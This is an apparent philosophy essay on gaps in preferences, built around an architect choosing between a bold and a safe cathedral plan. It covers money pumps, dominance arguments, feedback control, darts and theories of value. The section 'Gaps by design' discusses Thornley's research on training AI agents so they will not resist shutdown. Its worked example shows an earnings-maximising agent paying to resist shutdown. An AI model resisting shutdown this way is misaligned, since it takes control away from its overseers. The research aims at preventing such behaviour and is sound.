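Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that the gamble with bells is better. They assume transitivity, that an agent can ignore cases in which two gambles give the same outcome, and that only the probabilities matter when every outcome involved is comparable. In another draw from three tickets, a gamble gives the tall church on ticket 1, the bright church on ticket 2 and the ideal on ticket 3. Exchanging the tall church with the ideal, then the ideal with the bright church, then the ideal with the tall church leaves the bright church on ticket 1, the tall church on ticket 2 and the ideal on ticket 3. Each exchange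 involves the ideal and a church that the architect ranks below it, so none makes the gamble better or worse. Ticket 3 gives the ideal at the start and at the end, so he can ignore it. Tall on heads and bright on tails is therefore exactly as good as the reverse, and adding a bell to both churches in the reversed gamble makes it better than the original.

An architect with Allais's preferences would reject the second assumption.

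### The money pump

Anyone who accepts those three assumptions should take the bells. A different objection applies to every agent with a gap, whichever arrangement it chooses. Suppose the architect has a contract for the bold plan, and a developer offers to exchange it for the safe plan. He has no preference between them, so he may accept. The developer then offers to exchange the safe plan for a bold plan with a 39% chance of the ideal. Again he has no preference, so he may accept. If he accepts both offers, he ends up with a plan that is plainly worse than the one he started with.

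With scores from 0.2 to 0.8, the developer can repeat the trick until the architect holds a bold plan with a 21% chance of the ideal. If the architect then takes the safe plan, he will refuse to exchange it for a 20% chance of the ideal, because he prefers the safe plan. But if the developer stops at 21%, the architect has still lost almost half his original chance of the ideal.

Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. This one is weaker than the pump for cyclic preferences, because the architect's preferences permit each exchange without requiring it. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money-pump arguments against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

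In 2023 Sami Petersen and Elliott Thornley each defended a simple solution in which the agent refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down. The architect may give up the bold plan for the safe one, but he then refuses the 39% plan because he remembers giving up the bold plan at 40%. He never has to act against a preference, since he has none between the safe plan and the 39% plan.

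Johan Gustafsson, in his 2022 book on money pumps, rejects policies of this kind because they make a choice depend on the past, while he holds that rational choice should depend only on what can still happen. Suppose two architects with the same preferences both hold the safe plan and are offered a 39% chance, but only the first used to have the 40% plan. Under the rule, the first architect must refuse and the second may accept, although the same futures are open to both.

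The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan that seemed best at the start: what could it mean to choose against one's preferences to carry out an earlier plan? That is a good question for the architect with Allais's preferences, but it has less force here, where the architect's preferences leave two options open. He needs some way to pick, and avoiding a worse version of what he gave up seems better than tossing a coin.

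The dispute affects predictions about AI. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired an argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems will probably behave as if they maximise expected utility. Its premises are that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss, and that advanced systems will probably avoid such losses because they would interfere with acting competently. In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the argument fails. Petersen and Thornley's rule illustrates one weakness, since an agent that follows it can avoid the pump and keep its gaps. Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI instead of one, and thinks that working out what goals such a system would develop sometimes matters more than finding a formal model of how it decides.

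### The dominance argument

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) attack gaps without using trades. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, which first circulated as *Share the Sugar*, concerns which outcomes are better, for a person or overall, and not what an agent happens to prefer. It relies mainly on two principles:

- Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
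- Personal Good: if one lottery gives some people stochastically better prospects than another, and gives everyone else equally good prospects, it is better overall. The principle applies only when each person has the same chance of existing under both lotteries.

Suppose life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and a small pay rise for the artist would not change this. A fair coin toss will determine Ann's and Ben's careers.

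| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben is an artist |
| Second | Both are artists, and Ann has the pay rise | Both are bankers |

Under the first lottery, Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of either career. The second lottery gives them the same chances, but Ann also gets a pay rise if she becomes an artist. By Personal Good, the second lottery is better.

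If both are bankers in the second lottery, the outcome differs from either outcome of the first lottery in only one person's career. The careers are incomparable, so the outcomes seem incomparable too. If both are artists, the outcome again differs in one person's career, and Ann's pay rise is too small to settle the comparison. So no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery is not better, which contradicts Personal Good.

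One could therefore conclude that any two lives are comparable. Anyone who still holds that some lives are incomparable has to reject one of the principles, and Tarsney and colleagues think Negative Dominance is the most natural one to reject. Egalitarians have reasons to doubt Personal Good, but those reasons have no obvious connection with incomparability.

The set of scores shows why a defender might reject Negative Dominance. Each score puts the careers in a definite order. If it ranks the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, the outcome with two artists is better than both outcomes of the first lottery, because of Ann's pay rise. If it ranks the banker's life higher, the outcome with two bankers is better than both. So on every score, some outcome of the second lottery is better, but which one depends on the score. Tarsney and colleagues formulate a weaker principle that requires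 only this, and conjecture that it is consistent with their other assumptions when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

That reply is a problem for anyone who thought the architect could turn down the bells. The principle that permitted this, which compares the outcomes for each result of the coin, is stronger than Negative Dominance, so a philosopher who gives up Negative Dominance must give up that principle too.

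Lederman had already found a version of the conflict that involves only one person. A shopper can't rank gaining four apples and losing two oranges against making no trade, and can't rank gaining four oranges and losing two apples against it either. A coin toss between the two trades gains one apple and one orange on average, which the shopper would like. But the toss always results in one of the trades, and the shopper prefers neither to making no trade. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, gives up independence, and proves that such a theory is consistent.

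Francis and Gustafsson instead argue against Negative Dominance, using a choice between job packages. One option is a package with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between a package with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly would presumably choose the first option, because it is better on average in both respects. Yet that person may be unable to rank it against either package in the coin toss. They object that Negative Dominance puts too much weight on overall rankings and leaves out the reasons behind them. The example is strong, but it assumes that the averages matter to someone who will get only one package.

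None of this rules out the architect's original gap. He can rank all three buildings, so his outcomes have no gaps, and Negative Dominance lets him prefer either plan or neither. Tarsney and colleagues recognise that lotteries may remain incomparable even when every outcome is ranked, for instance because several attitudes to risk are reasonable, so they give a further argument. They replace the people in each possible outcome with different people, keeping the outcome equally good, and then move all these people into a single result of the draw. Nobody's chances change, so the lottery remains equally good, and comparing two lotteries reduces to comparing two very large populations. In the abstract of the April 2025 revision, they still claim that the argument rules out many gaps in rankings, including rankings of lotteries. But the method depends on spreading value over many interchangeable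 people, which the architect can't do with his vision of one cathedral.

### Gaps by design

Thornley has proposed deliberately leaving gaps in AI agents' preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. An agent that prefers to keep running may resist shutdown, and one that prefers to stop may seek it and be of little use. Exact indifference would be fragile, because any small advantage of running longer would make the agent prefer it, whereas a gap would remain despite small advantages.

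He calls a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. Under his proposal, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it might prefer to earn its user more money by a given shutdown time, but have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however much it would earn in either. This gap is wider than the architect's, which ends when the bold plan's chance of the ideal reaches 80%.

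On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. To train an agent to lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths, developers give it less reward when it repeatedly chooses the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by varying the length at random. Thornley and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method worked well on some simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Those agents could not have resisted shutdown in the ways that worry Thornley, so the result is more relevant to whether developers can train agents to lack these preferences than to whether doing so would keep a capable system safe.

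Most real decisions involve lotteries over trajectories. Suppose an agent can allow shutdown or spend $1 on making an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Earnings if shut down early | Earnings if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $5 | $10 | 90% |
| Resist | $4 | $9 | 10% |

An agent that maximised expected earnings would resist shutdown, because resisting earns $8.50 on average and allowing it earns $5.50. Thornley wants the agent to ignore how its choice changes the chances of each length. Such an agent would allow shutdown, because allowing it earns more at either length.

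The gaps alone don't guarantee this result. To keep the agent from preferring either length at any level of earnings, a set of scores would have to include some with a very large bonus for long trajectories and some with a very large bonus for short ones. The first kind favours resisting shutdown and the second favours allowing it, so the agent would have no preference between the two, and on Thornley's definition it would sometimes resist. He therefore adds other conditions, meant to ensure that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

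Another risk is that an agent that noticed the money pump might protect itself by ranking the pairs it had left unranked. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, but that matters less to Thornley than it would to the architect, who wants to know what he has reason to do. A developer only needs an agent that training can produce and that can follow such a plan.

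## Steering by feedback instead of comparing lotteries

An architect with a gap in his preferences could try to work in a way that doesn't require him to fill it. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo writes that great artists and architects keep moving in whichever direction seems likely to bring them closer to their goal. He compares this to a rocket with a fixed target, whose guidance system keeps checking whether the rocket is on course and adjusts the path if it isn't. The system doesn't calculate how good or bad it would be to miss in each direction. An architect who could build a cathedral this way would only ever be correcting the next mistake, so he might never have to say how much worse the compromise is than the ideal.

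### Selection and control

Ngo takes the contrast from Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*, which divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each one, and then output a single choice. Demski's example is simulated annealing, in which a computer repeatedly constructs and evaluates candidate solutions. Bad candidates do no harm, because only the final output matters and trying one candidate doesn't change how good the others are.

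A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile takes one path through the air, with partial feedback from its sensors, and each adjustment affects both the result and the adjustments that remain possible. A selection process needs some measure of quality to compare its candidates, but Demski points out that utility "need not be explicitly represented in the controller". A thermostat, for example, contains a target temperature and a rule for turning the heating on and off, but nothing that represents how much worse 15 degrees is than 18.

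*Control vs Selection*, a later post about the same distinction, uses building a house as an example. A builder can consider several blueprints and build only the best, which is selection, or start building and modify the house along the way, which is control. In these terms, the architect is selecting when he compares the bold and safe plans, and controlling when he moves a buttress on site.

Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller because it plays one game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Engineers also use search to design controllers, for instance when they train a robot in simulation. Demski considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction.

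A commenter on Demski's essay argued that search is needed only where control theory gives no answer. If a hot tub is too cold, nobody needs to simulate different patterns of switching the heater on and off, because leaving it on until the water is warm enough works at least as well. People search when they can't tell whether an action will bring them closer to their goal. Demski replied that search also works very well in chess, where the rules are perfectly known and nothing is hidden.

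The architect's problem is more like chess than like heating water. In the earlier example of the stone vault, neither the vault nor the buttresses alone would improve the plain church, so if he made only changes that improved the building immediately, he would stop at the plain church. To get further, he has to think two steps ahead and compare whole designs.

### When planning for the average is enough

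In some problems, a controller can ignore how uncertain the future is and choose the action that would be best if every uncertain quantity were certain to take its expected value. As QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* explains, Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 established this for problems that meet two main conditions. First, the dynamics are linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and random noise. Second, the loss is quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples the loss.

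The proof for one variable and one step is short. Suppose the top of a pillar is e centimetres east of its planned line. The architect can move it by u, and the ground will then shift it by a random amount w, with mean m and variance s². The final error is e + u + w, and its expected square is

E[(e + u + w)²] = (e + u + m)² + s²

The formula has no other term because w's deviations from its mean average out to zero. The architect can't affect s², so he should make the first term zero by choosing u = −(e + m). If the pillar is 3 cm too far east and the ground will shift it another 1 cm east on average, he should move it 4 cm west. The correction is the same whether the shift will be between 0 and 2 cm or could be as much as 10 cm in either direction, provided the average is the same.

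Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, extends the result to plans with several periods. The best action in the first period is the same as if all the uncertain quantities were equal to their means. The planner can take that action, see what happens, and solve the problem again from the new position, much as a rocket's guidance system does.

QuantEcon checks this numerically with a system that must hold one quantity near zero, where both errors and corrections are penalized. With its numbers, the best correction is about 52% of the current error, whether there is no noise or a lot. The expected penalty still rises in proportion to the variance of the noise. Hansen and Sargent (2004) write in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that the decision maker prefers less uncertainty but does not let it affect the decision.

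### The score behind the controller

The quadratic cost is itself a cardinal score, which the engineer supplies even if the finished controller never calculates it. Using a different power of the error can reverse the order of two gambles, as it can with distances from the ideal cathedral. An engineer who adopts the square therefore also chooses how to rank such gambles, even though the rocket's controller never has to compare them in flight.

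Sometimes the engineer doesn't need the score either. Suppose the ground shifts the pillar by an amount distributed symmetrically around its mean, with small deviations more likely than large ones. Aiming for the planned line then gives the highest chance of ending within any given distance of it. This aim stochastically dominates every other, so an architect who could only rank errors by size would choose it too. This is the best case for Ngo's comparison with the rocket, but it also requires that corrections are free and that equal misses in opposite directions are equally bad.

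If corrections take labour, the architect has to weigh that labour against the errors they prevent. Suppose moving the pillar by u adds a penalty of ru² to the squared error. The best correction then shrinks to (e + m)/(1 + r) in size. For the pillar that needs to move 4 cm, that is 2 cm if r is 1 and 1 cm if r is 3. The architect can't set r without knowing how bad a crooked pillar is compared with the labour of straightening it.

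If the noise is lopsided, the shape of the cost also matters. Suppose a wall has a 10% chance of sinking 10 cm and otherwise stays where it is, so it sinks 1 cm on average. Compared with building it to the exact height, building it 1 cm too high lowers the expected squared error from 10 to 9, the minimum, but raises the expected distance from the right height from 1 cm to 1.8 cm. A set of lecture notes also called *Certainty equivalence* (2024) proves that when the cost is distance, planning for the average can lead to almost three times the lowest achievable expected cost, but never more than three times.

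Even with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, an extra dislike of risk changes the best action. Hansen and Sargent consider one decision maker who applies an exponential penalty to bad prospects, and another who distrusts the model of the dynamics and prepares for the worst model close to it. For both, the best action depends on the amount of noise. In these cases, the architect's attitude to gambles affects how he should steer, though certainty equivalence seemed to make it irrelevant.

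### Why poor darts players should change their aim

Missing in one direction is often worse than missing in the other. If a rocket is landing beside the sea, a miss inland might damage a leg, while a miss toward the water loses the rocket. Its operators should aim a little inland, and how far depends on how much worse it is to lose the rocket than to damage it.

*A Statistician Plays Darts* (Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, 2011) studies a problem of this kind. The highest-scoring target on a dartboard is the triple 20, a narrow strip worth 60 points. A player who assumed every dart would land exactly where expected would always aim there. But the 20 lies between the 1 and the 5, so a near miss can score far less. The triple 19 is worth only 57, but the 19 lies between the 3 and the 7.

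A simplified version shows how the best target depends on accuracy. Suppose every dart that misses the triple lands in one of the two neighbouring numbers, with equal chances. A player who hits the triple with probability p then expects 60p + 3(1 − p) points from aiming at the triple 20 and 57p + 5(1 − p) from aiming at the triple 19. The two are equal at p = 0.4. A player who hits half the time does better aiming at the triple 20, which averages 31.5 points to the triple 19's 31, while one who hits 30% of the time does better aiming at the triple 19, which averages 20.6 points to the triple 20's 20.1.

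Tibshirani and colleagues used the real board. In their simplest model, darts land in a normal distribution around the aiming point, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. For each aiming point, they averaged the scores of all the places where the dart could land, weighted by probability. *Analysing the standard dartboard* reproduces the calculation and explains that it is a convolution of the board with the normal distribution, so a computer can quickly find the expected score for every aiming point. These expected scores form a heatmap of the board. To get a personal heatmap, a player throws about 50 darts at the double bullseye and enters the scores, and an algorithm uses them to estimate the player's spread.

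As σ grows, the best aiming point jumps from the triple 20 to the triple 19. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, place the jump at 1.6 cm, and *Analysing the standard dartboard* places it at about 1.7 cm. Players should therefore consider switching if fewer than half of their darts land within about 1.8 cm of where they aim. As accuracy falls further, the best point moves in an arc across the 7 and the 16 towards the bullseye, because a dart aimed near the centre is less likely to miss the board. The Conversation reports Tibshirani's estimate that a poor player averages 10.2 points when aiming at the triple 20 and 12.8 when throwing at random.

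The best aim depends on the shape of a player's errors as well as their size. Füllgraf and Gemmer found that if the vertical spread is twice the horizontal spread, which may be closer to how amateurs throw, the best aim jumps twice, first to the triple 19 and then to the 11. They calculated that moving the aim can score up to 7.5 more points per three darts than always aiming at the triple 20.

Darts players can do this calculation because each region of the board has a score. If only triple 20s counted, even a terrible player should keep aiming for them. But with only a ranking of the regions, nobody could work out at what accuracy to switch targets. The architect is in a similar position when he asks how unlikely the ideal must become before he should aim for the compromise.

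Players also can't steer a dart after releasing it. If they could guide it in flight well enough to hit the triple 20 every time, the values of the neighboring 1 and 5 wouldn't matter. So feedback makes the values of misses irrelevant only to the extent that it prevents them.

### Correcting a cathedral

Feedback can prevent some of the architect's errors. If a pillar leans when it is a metre high, the masons can take down a few courses and rebuild them. The architect only needs to see that the pillar is out of line and that rebuilding will straighten it. Once the pillar carries a vault, rebuilding it may be impossible. Feedback works best on errors that are still small and reversible, which are also the errors where the architect least needs a score.

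The architect has to choose between the bold plan and the safe plan before there is a building to correct. He also can't count on later corrections to improve the bold plan's odds, because its 40% chance of success and 60% chance of ending as a shell already account for every correction he expects to make, however good he is at making them.

But he might be able to postpone the choice. Suppose both plans can start with the same foundations, and laying them will reveal how firm the ground is. With probability 3/8 the ground is firm and the bold plan's chance of success rises to 90%. Otherwise its chance falls to 10%. The overall chance is still 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 40%. If he can't compare the compromise with a 40% chance of the ideal, he may still find it easy to compare the compromise with a 90% or 10% chance. He can lay the foundations, continue with the bold plan if the ground is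 firm, and otherwise build the compromise.

| Plan | Ideal | Compromise | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Foundations first | 33.75% | 62.5% | 3.75% |

If the shell scores 0 and the ideal scores 1, the third plan has a higher expected utility than both others whenever the compromise scores between 0.1 and 0.9. An architect whose set of scores for the compromise runs from 0.15 to 0.85 has no preference between the two original plans but prefers the third to both.

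This example makes a better case for feedback than the rocket does. Early feedback can replace a comparison the architect can't make with two that he can. This works only if the foundations suit both plans, waiting does little harm, and the news changes the chance enough to settle the choice. If firm ground raised the chance only to 50% and soft ground lowered it to 30%, he would probably be as unsure as before.

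### Choosing a distant goal

Ngo accepts that steering has limits. He thinks the idea makes most sense when an agent is already close to its goal, like a chief executive trying to keep a company on a stable upward path. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and first has to choose a plan based on how likely each one is to succeed. Dancers steer while they perform, but they first had to choose a piece, a style and a career.

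A commenter on *On Goal-Models* objected that choosing a career still counts as control in Demski's sense, because the student can live only one. A dancer would be selecting if she learned six dances, performed them all for her coach and kept the coach's favorite. This may be the better use of Demski's terms, but it doesn't help the architect, who still has to choose by imagining two plans when he will carry out only one.

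Choosing by the chance of success suits the student if every career short of chief executive is an equal failure. But it doesn't account for the architect's preference for the compromise over the shell.

Another comment describes the decision transformer, an agent that acts without comparing chances. It is a model trained to predict what happens in records of, for example, people playing Atari games. To make it act, one gives it the premise that the player eventually wins and has it predict the player's next move. It has no utility function and may be unable to output its probability of winning. The commenter calls the resulting agent decent but warns that it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to the goal.

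An architect who copies what successful builders usually did can choose the worse method. Suppose 900 past builders tried one method and 10% of them achieved their ideal, while 100 tried another and 50% did. Of the 140 successful builders, 90 used the first method, so the architect would choose it even though its success rate is a fifth of the other's. To avoid this mistake, he still has to compare the two methods' chances of success.

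### Steering by identity

Ngo then suggests that people's criteria for selecting plans come from another control process, in which people maintain certain conceptions of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". They choose goals and plans that fit these identities, and avoid evidence against them. On this view, a person selects a career or a cathedral plan as part of steering towards an identity, so the outermost process may be control after all.

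This could settle the architect's choice without a score. He will choose the bold plan if he sees himself as someone who never compromises, and probably the safe one if he sees himself as a servant of the parish. Many people plausibly make large decisions this way, since few calculate expected utilities first.

Whether an identity removes the comparison depends on what the identity is about. Suppose the architect wants to be the man who built a great cathedral. The bold plan gives him a 40% chance of being that man and a 60% chance of being the man who left the city with a ruin, while the safe plan makes him the builder of a decent church. He still has to compare two lotteries over three outcomes, but the outcomes are now versions of himself.

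An identity based on conduct avoids this, because he can be sure of living up to it. He refuses to compromise by choosing the bold plan, whatever happens to the building. But then the odds make no difference, so he would also have to choose a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of the ideal. If he instead thinks of himself as someone who takes bold but sensible risks, he has to decide whether a 60% chance of a shell is sensible, which is the question he was trying to avoid.

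The architect may also have several identities that favour different plans. One commenter asked Ngo where identities come from and what makes some preferable to others. Ngo replied that people adopt identities that fit their earlier ones, and that this process ultimately goes back to what their brains rewarded in the past. If so, the architect's history may explain why he finds one plan more natural, much as an engineer's cost function explains a controller's behaviour, but it doesn't give him a reason to agree with the result.

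A person who steers by a picture of himself can also protect that picture by avoiding bad news, just as a thermostat can reach its target reading if someone warms the sensor instead of the room. An architect who needs to believe that he never compromises has a motive not to examine the ground when he lays the foundations, because soft ground would be a reason to build the lesser church. If he skips the examination, he loses early feedback that could have spared him the hard comparison.

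## The argument that the comparison is the wrong question

Even with feedback or an identity, the architect must still choose a plan before he starts. But he might choose well without ranking the two lotteries, and several philosophers have given reasons to think that people should often choose this way. Their examples come from art, friendship, duty and changes in a person's values.

### Artists who refuse to compromise

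Ngo's reason in *On Goal-Models* is that great artists and architects are great partly because they won't compromise. But refusing to compromise is still a choice between the plans, because the safe plan is the compromise. An architect who turns it down on principle prefers the bold plan, even if he decides so quickly that he never feels he is comparing the two.

If he would accept the compromise once the chance of the ideal fell to 1%, he does care about the odds and has some threshold below which he would compromise. If he would refuse at any odds, he would again be giving up a guaranteed church for a one-in-a-million chance of the ideal.

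The evidence from great artists is also weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the people who gambled and failed. Suppose 500 architects choose the bold plan and 500 choose the safe one. City guides will later list 200 ideal cathedrals, all by architects who refused to compromise, but leave out the 300 architects who also refused and left shells. If the bold plan had only a 1% chance of success, there would be 5 ideal cathedrals and 495 shells, and every great architect would still have refused to compromise. So this fact about great architects can't show whether the gamble was good.

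Later generations may have reason to admire a gamble that was bad for the person who took it. A patron who pays for ten independent bold plans has a 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 99.4% chance of getting at least one ideal cathedral, and can be proud of that one whatever happens to the rest, but each architect gets only one of the ten results.

Ngo's remark is better read as a point about distraction. An architect who keeps thinking about the compromise might lose heart or hold back money for it, and so lower his chance of reaching the ideal from 40% to, say, 25%. He would then do better not to think about it while he works. This seems true of a lot of difficult work. But the advice is for an architect who has already committed to the bold plan, and it depends on comparing his chances with and without the distraction.

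### Friendship and money

People sometimes refuse a comparison because making it would damage the thing they value. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz discusses the offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks their indignation partly expresses the judgement that companionship and money can't be compared, and that this belief is "itself a qualification for having certain relations", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. He does not think companionship is worth more than money, because then people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and in his view they make no mistake. He thinks they have chosen a life that may be good in other ways, but that they aren't capable of companionship.

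If Raz is right, the outrage in the experiments on taboo trade-offs could reflect something true about the values involved. The architect could similarly suggest that someone who can state how much risk of a ruin he would accept for his vision may have only a strong taste for a certain kind of church rather than a real vision.

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, examines this argument with the example of a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end a friendship. As she reconstructs it, Raz's argument works by elimination. A friend who refuses the million can't think the friendship is worse than the money or exactly as good. But friends don't pay for friendships, and if friendship were better than money, buying one for $99.99 would be a bargain. The only possibility left is that the two are incomparable.

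Chang replies that somebody who thinks Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still be Eve's friend. She also points out that if friendship can't be compared with money, money can't be compared with friendship either, so it is hard to see how believing this could express a higher regard for friendship. And a friend who refuses to buy or sell friendship could still rank avoiding any direct exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. Raz accepts that such a ranking fits what friends do, but denies that it captures how they value friendship.

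For the architect, the most important reply concerns risk. Many people take a better-paid job far away although they may lose a friendship, and their friends are not indignant. Raz noticed this himself, and explains that companionship is one ingredient of a life that also includes work, and that people may strike their own balance between the two. Friendship therefore rules out giving up a friend for cash, but not accepting a job with a 30% chance that two friends will drift apart.

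The architect's choice is much more like the job. Both plans are attempts at a cathedral, and nobody has offered him money to betray his vision. If a neighbour offered him a fortune to leave off the tower, he might refuse to think about the sum. Raz's account would explain that refusal, but that account gives him no similar reason to refuse to think about the odds.

Chang suggests that people who call friendship and money incomparable usually mean that the friendship is "emphatically" better, that is, better than any amount of money. This needn't hold for every friendship; she thinks a strained acquaintance with the local butcher is worth less than a million dollars. The architect could likewise think that his ideal, if he were sure to get it, would be emphatically better than any number of decent churches. He could still give up a 40% chance of the ideal for eight churches, as the example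 with an upper limit on the value of churches showed.

### Duties and ways of valuing

Anderson's objection extends beyond ranking works of art to expected-utility theory's assumption that a rational agent ranks the ways the world might turn out and tries to bring about the better ones. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people fundamentally value other people, animals and things, and value them in different ways, such as with love, respect or awe. On her view, a state of the world matters because of the people, animals and things in it. Acting rationally means acting in a way that properly expresses these attitudes, which does not require a ranking of states.

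Tucker (2024) makes a related criticism of the idea that goods are abstract things like states of affairs. On his account, this idea took hold in the mid-twentieth century, when philosophers were trying to build a logic of intrinsic value, and it confuses goods with representations of them. The architect loves the cathedral itself, and "the cathedral exists" only represents it.

Anderson gives the example of someone who can save a dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In her view, people engaged in ordinary moral thinking ask what they owe to a mother and what they owe to friends, rather than putting the mother's life and the friendship on one scale. The life and the friendship play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them would be incoherent.

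The architect could likewise ask what he owes to the people involved. If the diocese paid for somewhere to worship, he may owe it a usable building, and should choose the safe plan. If it hired him to attempt a masterpiece and accepted the risk, he may owe it his best attempt. This is a sensible way to decide, and professionals often use it. But it requires him to know how much risk the agreement allows. Accepting a 60% chance of a shell would presumably break a promise to deliver a usable church, and accepting a 1% chance would not. If he sets a limit between the two, he faces the same threshold problems as the marksman and the skiers.

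Chang thinks Anderson's argument assumes that comparing a mother with a friend means measuring both in one unit and maximising the total. Anderson would be right to object to that kind of comparison, but one thing can be better than another without a shared unit, and a person can compare how well two actions fulfil a duty without maximising anything.

### Following the standards of a practice

Peli Grietzer goes further in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay about what kind of reasoning AI systems should use. Grietzer argues that rational people don't have final goals and instead act well by following the standards of practices such as mathematics, art and friendship. A practice here is a self-sustaining and self-developing network of actions, habits, resources and criteria for judging actions. Grietzer's formula for acting within one is "promote x x-ingly". For example,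 a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness by kind means.

This works only if excellent acts in a practice reliably lead to more of them. Grietzer finds this pattern in Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best work builds on earlier achievements and encourages later ones. When the pattern holds, a mathematician seldom has to choose between doing the best mathematics and doing what most helps mathematics, at least among mathematical actions. Grietzer allows exceptions, such as a billionaire promising the field $100 billion if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand.

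Grietzer also describes what can happen when people aim at the goal directly. Scientists who wanted only to maximise belief in the truth might spread their conclusions by fraud, bribery and threats. Science would then lose the process that corrects their mistakes.

An architect who reasoned this way would ask which plan is the better piece of architecture. Builders learn from one another's vaults, so a fine cathedral probably leads to others. But an architect's skill includes judging whether a client can afford to finish a design, and many good architects would call a plan with a 60% chance of ending as a shell a bad plan, while others would admire it. The standards of architecture settle his choice only if they already cover how much risk of ruin a bold design may carry.

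Grietzer still allows some comparisons. Someone choosing an excellent action may need to compare the paths that the practice could take from here. But Grietzer rejects questions such as whether Aristotle's greatness would be a reason to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy. This is a good objection to completeness, which covers even the strangest lotteries. The architect still has to choose, though, because the bold plan and the safe plan are two paths that the architecture of his city could take.

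For qualities such as kindness, which can apply to anything a person does, Grietzer proposes a formula. In symbols, the value of an action a is

V(a) = f(kindness of a) + g(expected total kindness of the agent's later actions, given a)

where f and g both have upper and lower limits, and g has the narrower range. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 2. An agent that could do something with an f of 9 might instead do something with an f of 8, if that made its later actions much kinder. It would never choose an action with an f below 7, because g can add at most 2.

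The formula explains why a kind person won't do something cruel now to become kinder later. But to use a similar formula for architecture, the architect would have to score each plan's excellence on a scale where differences mean something, then average the excellence of his later work over success and failure. He didn't have such numbers at the start, and following a practice hasn't given him any. Grietzer acknowledges in a note that one can still describe this kind of reasoning as maximising expected utility, though the utility function looks unnatural.

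### Whether a good reason needs a comparison

Chang (1997) takes nearly the opposite view in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, arguing that a choice between two alternatives can be justified only if they can be compared.

In the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, Chang considers a choice between going out to dinner and staying at home to grade papers. That the dinner will be fun seems a good enough reason to go, but it doesn't justify going if the dinner will be only mildly amusing and the papers are hilarious. Similarly, a promise to attend a friend's wedding doesn't justify going if you also promised to attend an uncle's funeral, and attending the funeral would better fulfil the duty to keep promises. Chang concludes that every reason that justifies a choice does so because of how the alternatives compare, even when the reason doesn't mention a comparison.

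If the architect says he chose the bold plan because it expresses his vision, Chang would reasonably ask whether the safe plan expresses it just as well or better. But the examples prove somewhat less than Chang concludes. In each, an unfavourable comparison defeats a reason, but this doesn't show that a reason fails when there is no comparison to defeat it. If the dinner and the papers were fun in such different ways that neither was more fun, going out because it will be fun would still seem reasonable.

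The comparison that Chang requires may be very loose. Two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. To argue that they are still comparable, she imagines a sequence of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart must then be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

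The same reasoning applies to the architect's plans. Suppose he prefers the safe plan to a bold plan with a 15% chance of the ideal, so the two are comparable. Raising the chance by one percentage point at a time never makes a large difference, so the safe plan should still be comparable with the bold plan at 40%. If he has a gap at 40%, meaning that neither plan is better and they aren't equally good, the plans would have to be on a par.

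This argument relies heavily on the claim about small differences. The safe plan can't remain better all the way up to 100%, so at some small step it must stop being better. Someone who believes in gaps can ask why a small step could bring about that change but could never make the plans incomparable.

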